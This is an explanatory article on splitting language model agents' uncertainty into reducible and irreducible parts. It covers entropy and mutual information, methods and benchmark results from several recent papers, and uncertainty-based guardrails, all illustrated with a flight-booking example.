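# Reducible and Irreducible Uncertainty in Language Model Agents, and Their Use in Safety Guardrails

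## What uncertainty means for a language model agent

A language model agent, or LLM agent, is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that pursues a task over several steps. It calls tools such as a search engine or a booking system, reads the results, and exchanges messages with a user. Uncertainty quantification assigns a number to how unsure a system is, or should be, about an answer, an action or an outcome. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the aim as machine learning systems that "know what they don't know". Most such research on language models has dealt with single questions and answers. An agent's mistakes have consequences outside the conversation because it can spend money, change a database or send a message that nobody can take back. But unlike a model answering a single question, an agent can also find out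 more before it answers or acts.

### A booking, step by step

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers what it presents as the first general formulation of uncertainty for agents, and illustrates it with an assistant that books flights. Suppose a customer in Chicago writes, "Book me a flight to Portland on Friday, under $400." The agent asks for her customer number. She sends it, the agent uses it to fetch her profile from the airline's database, and a second call to the database returns the Friday flights. Flights to both Portland, Oregon, and Portland, Maine, fit the budget, so the agent asks which one she means. She answers Maine, the agent books the seat, and the system sends back a confirmation.

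Everything the agent does in this exchange is an action, including the two questions, the database calls, the booking, and any planning step that has no effect outside the agent. An observation is what the agent receives in return, whether from a person or a tool. Oh and colleagues define the state as the log of the interaction so far, which the agent can read in full, and the condition of the airline's database, of which the agent sees only the parts its tool calls return. The trajectory is the full sequence of actions, observations and states from the first message until a stopping rule ends the task.

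With A for action, O for observation and E for state, turn t of the trajectory runs as follows:

Aₜ ~ P(· | Eₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁)

Eₜ = h(Eₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ)

Oₜ ~ P(· | Aₜ, Eₜ)

The tilde means "a random draw from" and the vertical bar means "given". The distribution over actions comes from the language model and its set of tools. The distribution over observations comes from users and tools, and the agent has no direct access to it. The update h is a fixed rule that adds the latest exchange to the log and makes any database change the action requires, though Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this step can also be random in real systems. Because actions and observations are random draws, the same opening message can lead to a correct booking on one run and a ticket for the wrong coast on another.

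### What more information can settle

Before the agent asked about the city, it didn't know which Portland the customer meant or whether her flight would leave late. It could find out which Portland by sending her one message. But if she is writing on Monday, no message or database search can establish whether Friday's flight will be late. The uncertainty about the city is reducible because the agent can get the information that would remove it through a stated set of actions. Uncertainty that would remain after the agent had taken all of those actions, such as whether the flight will be late, is irreducible.

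Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) draw the same contrast in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, using a coin and a word. Nobody can predict how a fair coin will land. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would remove that uncertainty.

Irreducible and reducible uncertainty have the older names aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The distinction is about as old as probability itself. *Duality*, a chapter of Ian Hacking's history of probability (2006), dates the subject's birth to the decade around 1660, and from early on the word "probability" covered both the frequencies of chance processes and reasonable degrees of belief. Engineers who study risk gave the distinction a working test. In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Kiureghian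 and Ditlevsen, 2009), an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric otherwise. Machine learning adopted both the names and the test, and both are now in dispute. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the test, and *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language model agents, shows that schools of thought disagree over what counts as irreducible.

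The old labels can mislead when applied to agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 120 papers, describes aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. Yet it gives as an example an underspecified instruction, which leaves out something the agent needs to carry it out correctly, and recommends asking a clarifying question. The Portland request is such an instruction, and a clarifying question does resolve the uncertainty.

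"Reducible" and "irreducible" are safer words if one specifies what the agent can do, with what resources and by when. If the fare expires at midnight and the customer is asleep, the agent cannot learn which Portland she means before it has to decide, so the uncertainty is irreducible for that decision. An agent that could wait until Friday to buy the ticket could check the departures board first, which would remove much of the uncertainty about the delay. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a classification problem in which two classes overlap when the data contain one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. They conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute, since both depend on how one sets up the problem.

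A single outcome can also involve both reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% with little data and little trust in the estimate. An agent might start with a rough guess that one flight in ten on a route leaves late, then look up the route's record and find that the true figure is one in four. The lookup improves the estimate but doesn't settle whether Friday's flight will be late.

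The source of an agent's uncertainty can matter when the agent has options besides committing immediately. If it had to book one flight now and could do nothing else, the source would make no difference because only the overall probabilities would count. Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute this argument to Bayesians and accept it for forced choices, but they reply that a decision maker can often refuse, delay, or act to learn more. An agent in conversation with its customer can usually do any of these. Oh and colleagues accordingly hold that uncertainty early in a task should prompt questions and lookups, whose results can reduce it before the agent commits.

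### Entropy and mutual information

Comparing such cases takes numbers. A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have. For a 90/10 split the sum is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

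Mutual information, also called expected information gain, is how much learning one quantity is expected to reduce the entropy of another. Suppose the agent starts at 50/50 between the two Portlands, an entropy of 1 bit. If the customer always answers clearly, her answer has 1 bit of mutual information with the destination. Suppose the agent instead looks up her last trip to a Portland, and nine in ten customers mean the same city as last time. Whichever city it finds, the probabilities become 90/10 and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The lookup therefore provides 0.53 bits, about half as much information as asking, but it does not interrupt her.

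The definition uses the word "expect" because a single observation can leave an agent less sure than it was. An agent that began at 90/10 in favor of Oregon and then found a past trip to Maine would move to 50/50, and its entropy would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Averaged over everything the lookup might return, though, the entropy cannot rise.

If the chance of a late departure is 10%, its entropy is 0.47 bits, the same as that of the destination after the lookup. Entropy alone therefore can't distinguish reducible from irreducible uncertainty. The distinction depends on the mutual information between each unknown and the observations the agent can still obtain. A clear answer from the customer would remove all 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the destination but none of the uncertainty about the delay.

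### Where the scores come from, and how to judge them

We can make up the 90% in an invented example, but we have to estimate it for a real agent. There are three common ways to do this.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every candidate for the next token. Token-probability methods use these probabilities to compute an uncertainty score, such as the average negative log probability of the generated tokens. This requires no extra model runs, but Oh and colleagues point out that the probabilities are not consistently available for most frontier models.

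Measuring agreement between repeated samples requires only the model's output text. If a model answers the same question ten times and eight of the answers are Oregon, the score is 0.8. This takes ten runs instead of one, which Oh and colleagues consider too much computation for long tasks.

Verbalized confidence is the probability a model gives, when asked, that it is right. This method works with any model and costs almost nothing extra. However, Oh and colleagues observe that it lacks theoretical grounding, and Lin and colleagues describe systematic overconfidence as a common limitation.

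The score may be a poor guide to how often the agent is right, whichever method produces it. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Rudner and Toner give the example of a system that reads eye scans. If it is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease do show disease. An overconfident system is right less often than its scores imply, and an underconfident one more often. Rudner and Toner also explain why the raw scores of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, tend to be unreliable. Training aims at accurate outputs, so there is no particular reason to think that an answer scored 99.9% is more reliable than one scored 95%. The scores must also sum to one across the listed options, even when the right answer isn't among them. An agent has the same problem if it divides its probability between Portland,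 Oregon, and Portland, Maine, when the customer means Portland, Texas.

Calibration is also not enough. An agent that completes 70 of every 100 tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports give no hint of which 30 tasks will fail. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates failures from successes. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent that always reports 70% gets 0.5. An agent that reported 99% on every success and 98% on every failure would get 1, but it would be grossly overconfident about its failures, and a rule that stopped it when its confidence was below 90% would never stop it.

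### The same risk, a different response

A rule like that is a simple runtime guardrail, a check that runs while the agent works and can allow, delay, redirect or block an action. Oh and colleagues call uncertainty quantification a key building block for safety guardrails. For medical agents, they imagine it as a gatekeeper that would let the agent work alone while uncertainty is low and bring in a human once a lot has accumulated.

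Lin and colleagues explain why a threshold on a risk score can be insufficient even when the score is well calibrated. Two agents may be equally likely to fail but differ greatly in how easily they could recover. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it, but one that emails the wrong person may do irreversible damage.

In the flight booking, suppose that one ticket has a 10% chance of being for the wrong Portland, and that another, for the right city, has a 10% chance of a delay that makes the customer miss a connection. The sensible response to the doubt about the city is to ask her, which takes one message. Asking her does nothing about the delay, but an earlier flight, a fare she can change, or a warning before she pays would help. A guardrail that receives only the 10% figure has to treat the two bookings alike. To respond properly, it also needs information about whether the agent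 could still do anything to lower the figure, and how much harm would follow from going ahead and being wrong. It can then weigh the effort of finding out against the harm that finding out would avoid.

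## Methods that split the uncertainty of a single answer

Nobody can tell from total entropy alone whether an answer is uncertain because the customer left out information or because the outcome has not been decided yet. Researchers have mostly tried to separate the two cases for a single answer to a single prompt, and most of their methods use the same equation.

### The entropy identity

Call the answer Y, and let Z be something unobserved that affects it, such as which Portland the customer means. Z is a hidden variable. The overall probability of an answer y is its probability under each value z, averaged according to how likely each value is:

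p(y) = Σ p(z) p(y | z), summed over z

For any y and z that can occur together, it is also true that

log₂(1/p(y)) = log₂(1/p(y | z)) + log₂(p(y | z)/p(y))

because adding the two logarithms on the right cancels p(y | z). Averaging each part over all pairs of y and z, with likelier pairs counting for more, gives

H(Y) = E[H(Y | Z)] + I(Y; Z)

H(Y) is the total entropy of the answer. E[H(Y | Z)] is the entropy that remains, on average, after someone learns Z. I(Y; Z) is the mutual information, the expected fall in entropy from learning Z.

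Suppose the customer asks, "What's the code for Portland airport?" She is equally likely to mean Oregon or Maine, and the model knows both codes. It answers PDX or PWM with equal probability, so the entropy of its answer is 1 bit. Once she says which Portland she means, only one answer is left. The identity is then 1 = 0 + 1, where 0 is the entropy that remains after clarification and the 1 on the right is the entropy that clarification removes.

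Now suppose she asks, "Will my flight to Portland leave late?", and the chance is 50% whichever city she means. The answer again has 1 bit of entropy, but naming the city removes none of it, so the identity becomes 1 = 1 + 0. In a mixed case, where the Oregon flight is late 90% of the time and the Maine flight 10% of the time, the total is still 1 bit, and naming the city removes 0.53 bits and leaves 0.47.

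A method can account for the possible readings of a question and still measure only the total uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) identifies this flaw in a 2023 method by Zhang and Choi for predicting how much a clarifying question would improve an answer. The method simulates what the user might have meant, pools the resulting answers and computes their entropy, H(Y), which is 1 bit for the airport code and 1 bit for the delay. The quantity they wanted to predict is I(Y; Z).

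The bit that remains in the delay example is irreducible only with respect to the city, and a weather forecast might still reduce it. Suppose the forecast is equally likely to move the chance of a delay to 90% or to 10%. Applying the identity with the forecast as the hidden variable splits the remaining bit into 0.53 bits that the forecast would remove and 0.47 bits that it would not. The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty therefore depends on the choice of hidden variable.

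### Why one fixed model is not enough

The hidden variable is traditionally the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over them. A deep ensemble approximates that distribution by training several networks from different starting points. If every network gives the same 50/50 answer, the uncertainty probably comes from noise in the data. If each network gives one answer a high probability but they disagree on which, they probably had too little training data. Mutual information measures this disagreement.

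A language model normally comes with one set of parameters. All the probability is then on a single value of Z, so learning Z gives no information about the answer, and the mutual information is zero for every question. Asking the model ten times doesn't help, because all ten answers come from the same distribution. They give an estimate of the total entropy but don't show how a differently trained model would have answered.

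Training several large models is too expensive for most purposes, and users of a closed model can't change its parameters. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried a cheaper substitute. They gave ChatGPT five different sets of worked examples and treated the results as five models. They tested this on questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators marked some questions as ambiguous and others as clear. The average entropy within each "model" should have been higher for the ambiguous questions, but it was 0.13 for both groups.

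### Varying the reading of the prompt

Hou and colleagues therefore left the model alone and varied the question. Their method, input clarification ensembling, has three steps:

1. A language model acting as a clarifier writes several versions of the question, each with one possible reading spelled out. For "Who is the president of this country?", one version specifies that the country is the US.
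2. The target model answers each version ten times. A language model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the share of answers in each group serves as its probability.
3. The entropy of the pooled answers estimates H(Y), and the average entropy within each version estimates E[H(Y | Z)]. The difference is the mutual information, which is high when different readings lead to different answers.

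The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with closed models. But even five versions require fifty answers, plus the calls to write the versions and group the answers.

On 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 as the target model and GPT-4 as the clarifier, the mutual information distinguished ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.72. Total entropy and the model's stated confidence that the question was ambiguous both scored 0.55. When Hou and colleagues replaced GPT-4's clarifications with the dataset's own, the AUROC rose to 0.90, so much of the error came from the clarifier. If the clarifier leaves out Portland, Maine, for example, the method will treat a question about Portland as clear. The AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.72 on AmbigQA, on AmbigInst, a set of instructions that Hou and colleagues generated with ChatGPT to be obviously ambiguous.

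Clear questions should have mutual information close to zero, but on AmbigQA they averaged 0.28, against 0.67 for ambiguous ones. Small samples may explain some of the 0.28. In the delay question, the true mutual information is zero, but if only one answer is drawn per city, each city's answer appears certain. The two answers differ half the time, which looks like 1 bit of mutual information, so the estimate averages half a bit. Drawing ten answers per city reduces the average error to about 0.04 bits, but the error is larger for open-ended questions with many possible answers.

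Grouping answers also requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. "Somewhat high" and "extremely high" are different temperatures, but they are closer to each other than either is to "freezing". *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) keeps the clarifications but replaces the groups with degrees of similarity. Its spectral method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings near each other. It then puts the similarity between every pair of answers, from 0 to 1, in a square matrix and divides the matrix by the number of answers. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix (numbers that summarize its structure) are never negative and sum to one, so the method can treat them as probabilities and compute their entropy, which physicists call the von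 Neumann entropy.

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical answers give eigenvalues of 1 and 0, so the entropy is zero. Unrelated answers give 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. A similarity of 0.8 gives 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.47 bits.

The split still works with this new entropy, since Walha and colleagues prove that it works for any concave measure of uncertainty. A measure is concave if a mixture of distributions never has less uncertainty than its components have on average. The uncertainty of the mixture is then the average uncertainty within each reading plus a remainder that is never negative. With ordinary entropy, the remainder is the mutual information.

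Walha and colleagues reran the earlier method alongside their own on two newer models, with GPT-4o as the clarifier. The table gives each method's AUROC for detecting ambiguity and its average time per AmbigQA question with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures only total uncertainty.

| Method | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 | Seconds per question |
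|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 4 |
| Input clarification ensembling | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 140 |
| Spectral method | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 32 |

The spectral method's advantage over semantic entropy does not come from using more answers. It used 57 answers per question on average, but giving semantic entropy the same number raised its AUROC on AmbigQA with Phi-4 only from 0.53 to 0.55. The advantage over input clarification ensembling is less certain. It almost disappears on AmbigQA with Llama 4, and with the largest Qwen-3 model input clarification ensembling scored slightly higher, at 0.653 to 0.648. The large gains are on AmbigInst, where Walha and colleagues set the scale of the similarity function to 100 instead of the usual 1 because answers in that dataset have unusually similar embeddings. A system that receives many kinds of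 requests would need a way to choose this scale.

### Opposite names for the same term

In an ensemble of models, researchers call the mutual information epistemic uncertainty and the remaining entropy aleatoric uncertainty. Hou and colleagues treat the interpretation of the prompt as the hidden variable, and they call the mutual information aleatoric and the remaining entropy epistemic. Walha and colleagues follow this naming.

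Hou and colleagues count the ambiguity as irreducible because a model won't discover which Portland this customer has in mind, however much it learns about airports. But they also propose letting the user choose among several clarified versions of her request, which would remove the ambiguity. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out this contradiction and prefer a framework from the statistics of the 1950s and 1960s that treats any source of new information as an experiment. Epistemic uncertainty is then whatever the available experiments can reduce, whether they vary the model or clarify the question. Under this definition, the mutual information is epistemic in both cases, and what counts as ambiguous depends on the model that has to interpret the request.

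Calling the remaining entropy epistemic is also questionable. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it estimates epistemic uncertainty only if ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and that even then it departs from the traditional definition. In the delay example, the entire bit of entropy would count as epistemic, although much of it may be due to chance.

The choice of names could change what a guardrail does. Suppose a developer uses the labels of Hou and colleagues in the rule "ask the customer when epistemic uncertainty is high". The agent would ask which city the customer means when she wants to know about the delay, even though her reply wouldn't help. It would not ask when she wants the airport code, although her reply would resolve the uncertainty. A rule based on the mutual information between the agent's answer and her possible replies avoids this problem, whatever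 that quantity is called.

### Predicting what a larger model would know

Clarifying a question reveals little about whether a model lacks knowledge. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) approached that problem without the entropy identity, by looking for places where a small model is unsure and a much larger one is not. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that is unsure there lacks a fact. But a better model would still be unsure after "Vänern is", because many continuations are natural.

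To label their data, they ran LLaMA models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters on the same Wikipedia articles, all created after the models' training data ended. If the small model was uncertain about the next token and the large model's entropy was close to zero, they labeled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model was also uncertain, they labeled it "aleatoric-like". They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the small model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while processing the text). Only training requires the large model, so the probe adds almost no computation to running the small one. The probe requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on closed models.

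The best probes had an AUROC above 0.9 on text like their training data, and probes trained on Wikipedia stayed above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as computer code. The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how unsure the small model was. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate probes on tokens for which the small model's entropy fell within a narrow band. They also balanced the two groups by the preceding token.

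These results are for an easy version of the task. Ahdritz and colleagues left out the intermediate cases and compared tokens for which the large model's entropy was near zero with tokens for which it was about as high as the small model's. Their labeling method also misclassifies uncertainty as aleatoric when neither model has learned the relevant fact. The probe detects uncertainty that switching to the larger model would remove. This is useful for an agent that can hand a question to a larger model, but it does not directly indicate whether a database or the user could help.

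Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels. It takes several candidates for the next token and, for each one, builds a new prompt containing the original text, the candidate, and the original text again. If the model lacks knowledge, it should tend to copy the candidate, because the prompt appears to supply the missing fact. If the text has many natural continuations, the candidate should affect the model's prediction less. The score is the lowest entropy across the new prompts. It predicted the large model's confidence better than chance, though Ahdritz and colleagues claim only "non-trivial" accuracy. In the same year, Yadkori and colleagues proposed a similar method, iterative prompting, in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*. It puts a model's earlier answers back into its prompt.

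### Bounding the split with imagined examples

Later work applied the same identity with a different hidden variable. A language model can learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. One theory is that the model behaves as if it were inferring a hidden rule that produced the examples. More examples would reduce uncertainty about the rule, but any randomness that the rule itself allows is irreducible. The identity is hard to apply here because nobody can read the rule out of the model or sample alternatives to it.

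*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) estimates the entropy that would remain in an answer if the rule behind the prompt's examples were known. The method adds an auxiliary question to the prompt and obtains the model's probabilities for its possible answers. It then adds each possible answer in turn, measures the entropy of the original answer, and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities.

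Suppose the examples in a prompt leave two rules equally plausible: flights on this route are late either 90% of the time or 10% of the time. The model's forecast for the next flight is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the rule would reduce this to 0.47 bits, so 0.47 bits are irreducible and 0.53 bits are reducible. The method has the model generate an imagined flight and then forecast the next one. If the imagined flight is late, the 90% rule becomes 90% likely, and the chance that the next flight is late becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This forecast has an entropy of 0.68 bits, as does the forecast after an imagined punctual flight. The method therefore gives an upper bound of 0.68 bits on the irreducible uncertainty and a lower bound of 0.32 bits on the reducible uncertainty.

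These are bounds because one more example can't be more informative about the answer than the rule itself, provided the examples are related only through the rule. Some auxiliary questions give tighter bounds than others, so the method tries several and keeps the lowest estimate of the irreducible part. Jayasekera and colleagues tried 20 rephrasings of each question in their question-answering tests. With yes-or-no answers, each rephrasing takes one prediction for the auxiliary question and two for the original, so 20 rephrasings take 60 predictions.

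The argument also assumes that the order of the examples makes no difference, which is often false for language models, so Jayasekera and colleagues average the predictions over shuffled orders. They also average the forecast over the imagined answers to each auxiliary question and discard the question if the result differs from the original forecast, since imagining an example shouldn't by itself change the forecast. They acknowledge that a model can pass this check and still not behave as the theory assumes.

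When Jayasekera and colleagues added examples in a synthetic classification task, the epistemic estimate fell and the aleatoric estimate stayed fairly stable, as the theory predicts. The results on real questions were mixed. The team put 15 examples from one dataset in the prompt and tested whether the scores could identify questions from a different dataset, where the model should be less sure of the rule. The epistemic score did better than total uncertainty in four of six pairings, but in one of those four its AUROC was only 0.48, which is worse than guessing. In one of the two pairings where it did worse, its AUROC was 0.47, compared with 0.68 for total uncertainty.

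The split looked more useful in a game that requires exploration. The model repeatedly chose among five buttons with unknown chances of a reward, and received a bonus for choosing buttons it was uncertain about. A bonus based on total uncertainty can keep the model choosing a button just because its rewards are random. Basing the bonus on epistemic uncertainty alone reduced the average loss in the worst 30% of runs in all six settings. In one setting, the loss fell from 0.199 to 0.092 per choice. However, a standard algorithm without a language model did better than the epistemic version on the same measure in five of the six settings.

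### Three scores that do not add up

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, gave up on splitting a single total. Partly because other researchers argue that the old two-way division fails for language models, they measure three possible sources separately. Each score is the entropy of a set of answers grouped by meaning, and each set varies one thing while the rest stays fixed:

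- For input ambiguity, GPT-5-nano writes five paraphrases of the question and the target model answers each once.
- For knowledge gaps, five copies of the model, each lightly retrained with a different random seed, answer the original question.
- For decoding randomness, one model answers the original question five times, with chance influencing its choice of tokens.

The first and third scores need about five answers each, but the knowledge score also requires five rounds of training and access to the model's parameters. Taparia and colleagues caution that the scores overlap and don't sum to a total. In the airport code example, repeated sampling can produce both PDX and PWM because the question is ambiguous, so the ambiguity also appears as decoding randomness.

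They tested how well each score predicted wrong answers on TriviaQA (factual questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table gives the AUROC.

| Dataset and model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

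The knowledge score was no better than guessing in three of the four tests, even on TriviaQA, where missing facts ought to matter most. This may be because the five copies were too similar. They started from the same model and had only one pass of light training, so they could easily have the same gaps and give the same wrong answers. If the score is therefore nearly the same for every question, its AUROC will be about 0.5.

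Taparia and colleagues' input score did better on TriviaQA, but its name is misleading. It measures sensitivity to wording, which may predict errors without showing whether the user should clarify anything. The paraphrases are supposed to keep the original meaning, so a paraphrase of the Portland question still doesn't mention a state. A model that always assumes Oregon would answer PDX five times and score zero. Input clarification ensembling would give the same question a high score, as long as the clarifications included Maine.

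### Do the scores track their sources?

Predicting errors is a poor test of a split, because any source of uncertainty can cause an error. Detecting ambiguous questions is more specific, but it relies on the judgment of annotators, who may not find the same questions ambiguous as a model does. If the split is meant to help decide whether to ask the user for clarification, a better test is to clarify the question and measure how far the entropy falls.

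Nan, He and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* Their method has another language model read ten answers to a question and diagnose why they disagree. For example, when asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, noting that he served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, noting that he took office in July. The answers agree on the facts but interpret "in 1920" differently, so they disagree because the question is ambiguous. For each uncertain question, the diagnosing model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, attributes the uncertainty to ambiguity in the question, a gap in the answering model's knowledge, or both.

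Clarification reduced the entropy of Llama 3 8B's answers to AmbigQA questions by 37% for questions labeled ambiguous, 24% for those labeled knowledge gaps, and 28% for those labeled both. The corresponding reductions for GPT-3.5 were 42%, 30% and 32%. The labels therefore predict the effect of clarification only weakly. Nan and colleagues write that clarification has little effect on knowledge gaps, yet in their results it reduced entropy about two-thirds as much for knowledge gaps as for ambiguous questions. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, GPT-3.5's reductions were nearly the same for the two labels, at 28% and 24%.

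Some of the fall in entropy may come from how Nan and colleagues selected the questions. They chose questions whose entropy was high in one sample of ten answers. Some of those samples will have been unusually varied by chance, so a second sample would tend to have lower entropy even without clarification. Asking the original questions again would show how large this effect is, and whether clarification makes any difference for the questions labeled as knowledge gaps.

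Nan and colleagues tested the knowledge label by supplying the knowledge that was supposedly missing. For uncertain physics and chemistry questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the diagnosing model named the missing concept, and a web search supplied a short passage about it. GPT-4o's accuracy on the physics questions rose from 30% to 72%, and its entropy fell by 47%. Llama 3 8B improved only from 28% to 35%. Of the 40 questions that Nan and colleagues inspected by hand, 23 still had wrong answers after the search, usually because of faulty logic or arithmetic. An apparent lack of knowledge may therefore be a failure to use knowledge, which a search won't fix. It is also unclear how much of GPT-4o's improvement depended on the diagnosis, since a web search based on the question alone might have found an equally useful passage.

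## Which sources of an agent's uncertainty can be reduced

Researchers can give the same quantity opposite names because they disagree about what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. *Position*, by Michael Kirchhof, Gjergji Kasneci and Enkelejda Kasneci, lists seven schools of thought and argues that the labels are too limited for language model agents. Other researchers accept much of this criticism but still separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty, based on what someone can find out and which decision depends on it.

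### Definitions that disagree

Suppose a model has concluded that flights on a route are either always late or never late, and considers the two equally likely. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree would call it maximal, because the two give opposite forecasts. Those who measure it by how many hypotheses still fit the data would call it close to zero, because only two are left. Others measure it by how much training data resembles the case, and could give either answer.

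Researchers also disagree about which errors count as aleatoric uncertainty. If delays follow a curve over the year and a developer fits a straight line, the line's predictions will contain errors however much data the developer collects. Some researchers count these errors as aleatoric because more data can't remove them. Others don't, because fitting a curve instead would remove them.

Kirchhof and colleagues add that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to tell apart in practice. They cite a 2024 study in which Mucsányi and colleagues compared many estimation methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two scores, where 1 means that both rank the inputs identically. The two scores were also about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting where human annotators disagree. The example that Kirchhof and colleagues reproduce from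 the study covers image classifiers, so it doesn't establish how closely the scores would match for an agent.

High correlations could mean that the distinction is unsound or merely that the estimates are poor. Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues favor the second explanation in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). Suppose a model knows nothing about a route and treats every delay rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It forecasts a delay with 50% probability, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and the entropy identity splits that bit into 0.28 reducible and 0.72 irreducible bits. But enough records would eventually remove the whole bit if flights on the route are never late, and none of it if they are late exactly half the time. The 0.28 figure averages over all the rates the model considers possible, so it can be far off for the actual route. In the paper's simulations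 with simple statistical models, such errors shrank as the models received more data.

More training doesn't always improve estimates of epistemic uncertainty. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Robin Young trained groups of eight small networks on an artificial problem designed to have 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The usual estimate of this uncertainty, the disagreement among the networks, fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. The networks had all learned the same hedged forecast, so they agreed even though the epistemic uncertainty remained.

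### What changes when a system can ask

The most important objection for agents is that the same uncertainty can be called either aleatoric or epistemic, and perfect estimates would not resolve this. A conventional classifier has to work with the input it receives, but a chatbot can change its input by asking a question. If a customer has written only "Portland", we can call the uncertainty about the city aleatoric because nothing in the conversation so far settles it, or epistemic because the next message could.

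Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had described the same ambiguity in engineering. In their account, an uncertainty counts as epistemic while the decision maker is still gathering information and becomes aleatoric when the gathering stops. It becomes epistemic again if someone thinks of another test. They concluded that modelers use the labels to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues apply this to chatbots and propose that researchers work on three other topics instead.

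One is underspecification, in which they include unclear tasks. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, are ambiguous.

The next is what they call interactive learning, in which the agent chooses follow-up questions to improve its answer to the current request. An agent that asks too many questions will exhaust the user's patience, while one that never asks must either cover every possibility at length or make unstated assumptions. A model may also ask a question only because similar conversations in its training data contained it, even when the user has already answered it.

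They end by discussing how to express the remaining uncertainty. An agent could explain that both Portlands fit the request, that the customer has traveled to both before, and that naming the state would settle it, instead of attaching "50%" to a booking. Kirchhof and colleagues concede that a number is more practical when the recipient is another automated system, such as a guardrail that applies a threshold. They also accept that the old labels are useful for deciding what training data to collect, if researchers define them each time.

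### Reducible by whom, and for which decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues agree that two labels cannot cover everything researchers want to measure, and they offer a precise replacement. They start from a decision and a loss, a number for how bad each outcome would be. Uncertainty is the loss the agent expects from the action that looks best under its current beliefs. The reducible part is how much the agent expects further information to lower that loss.

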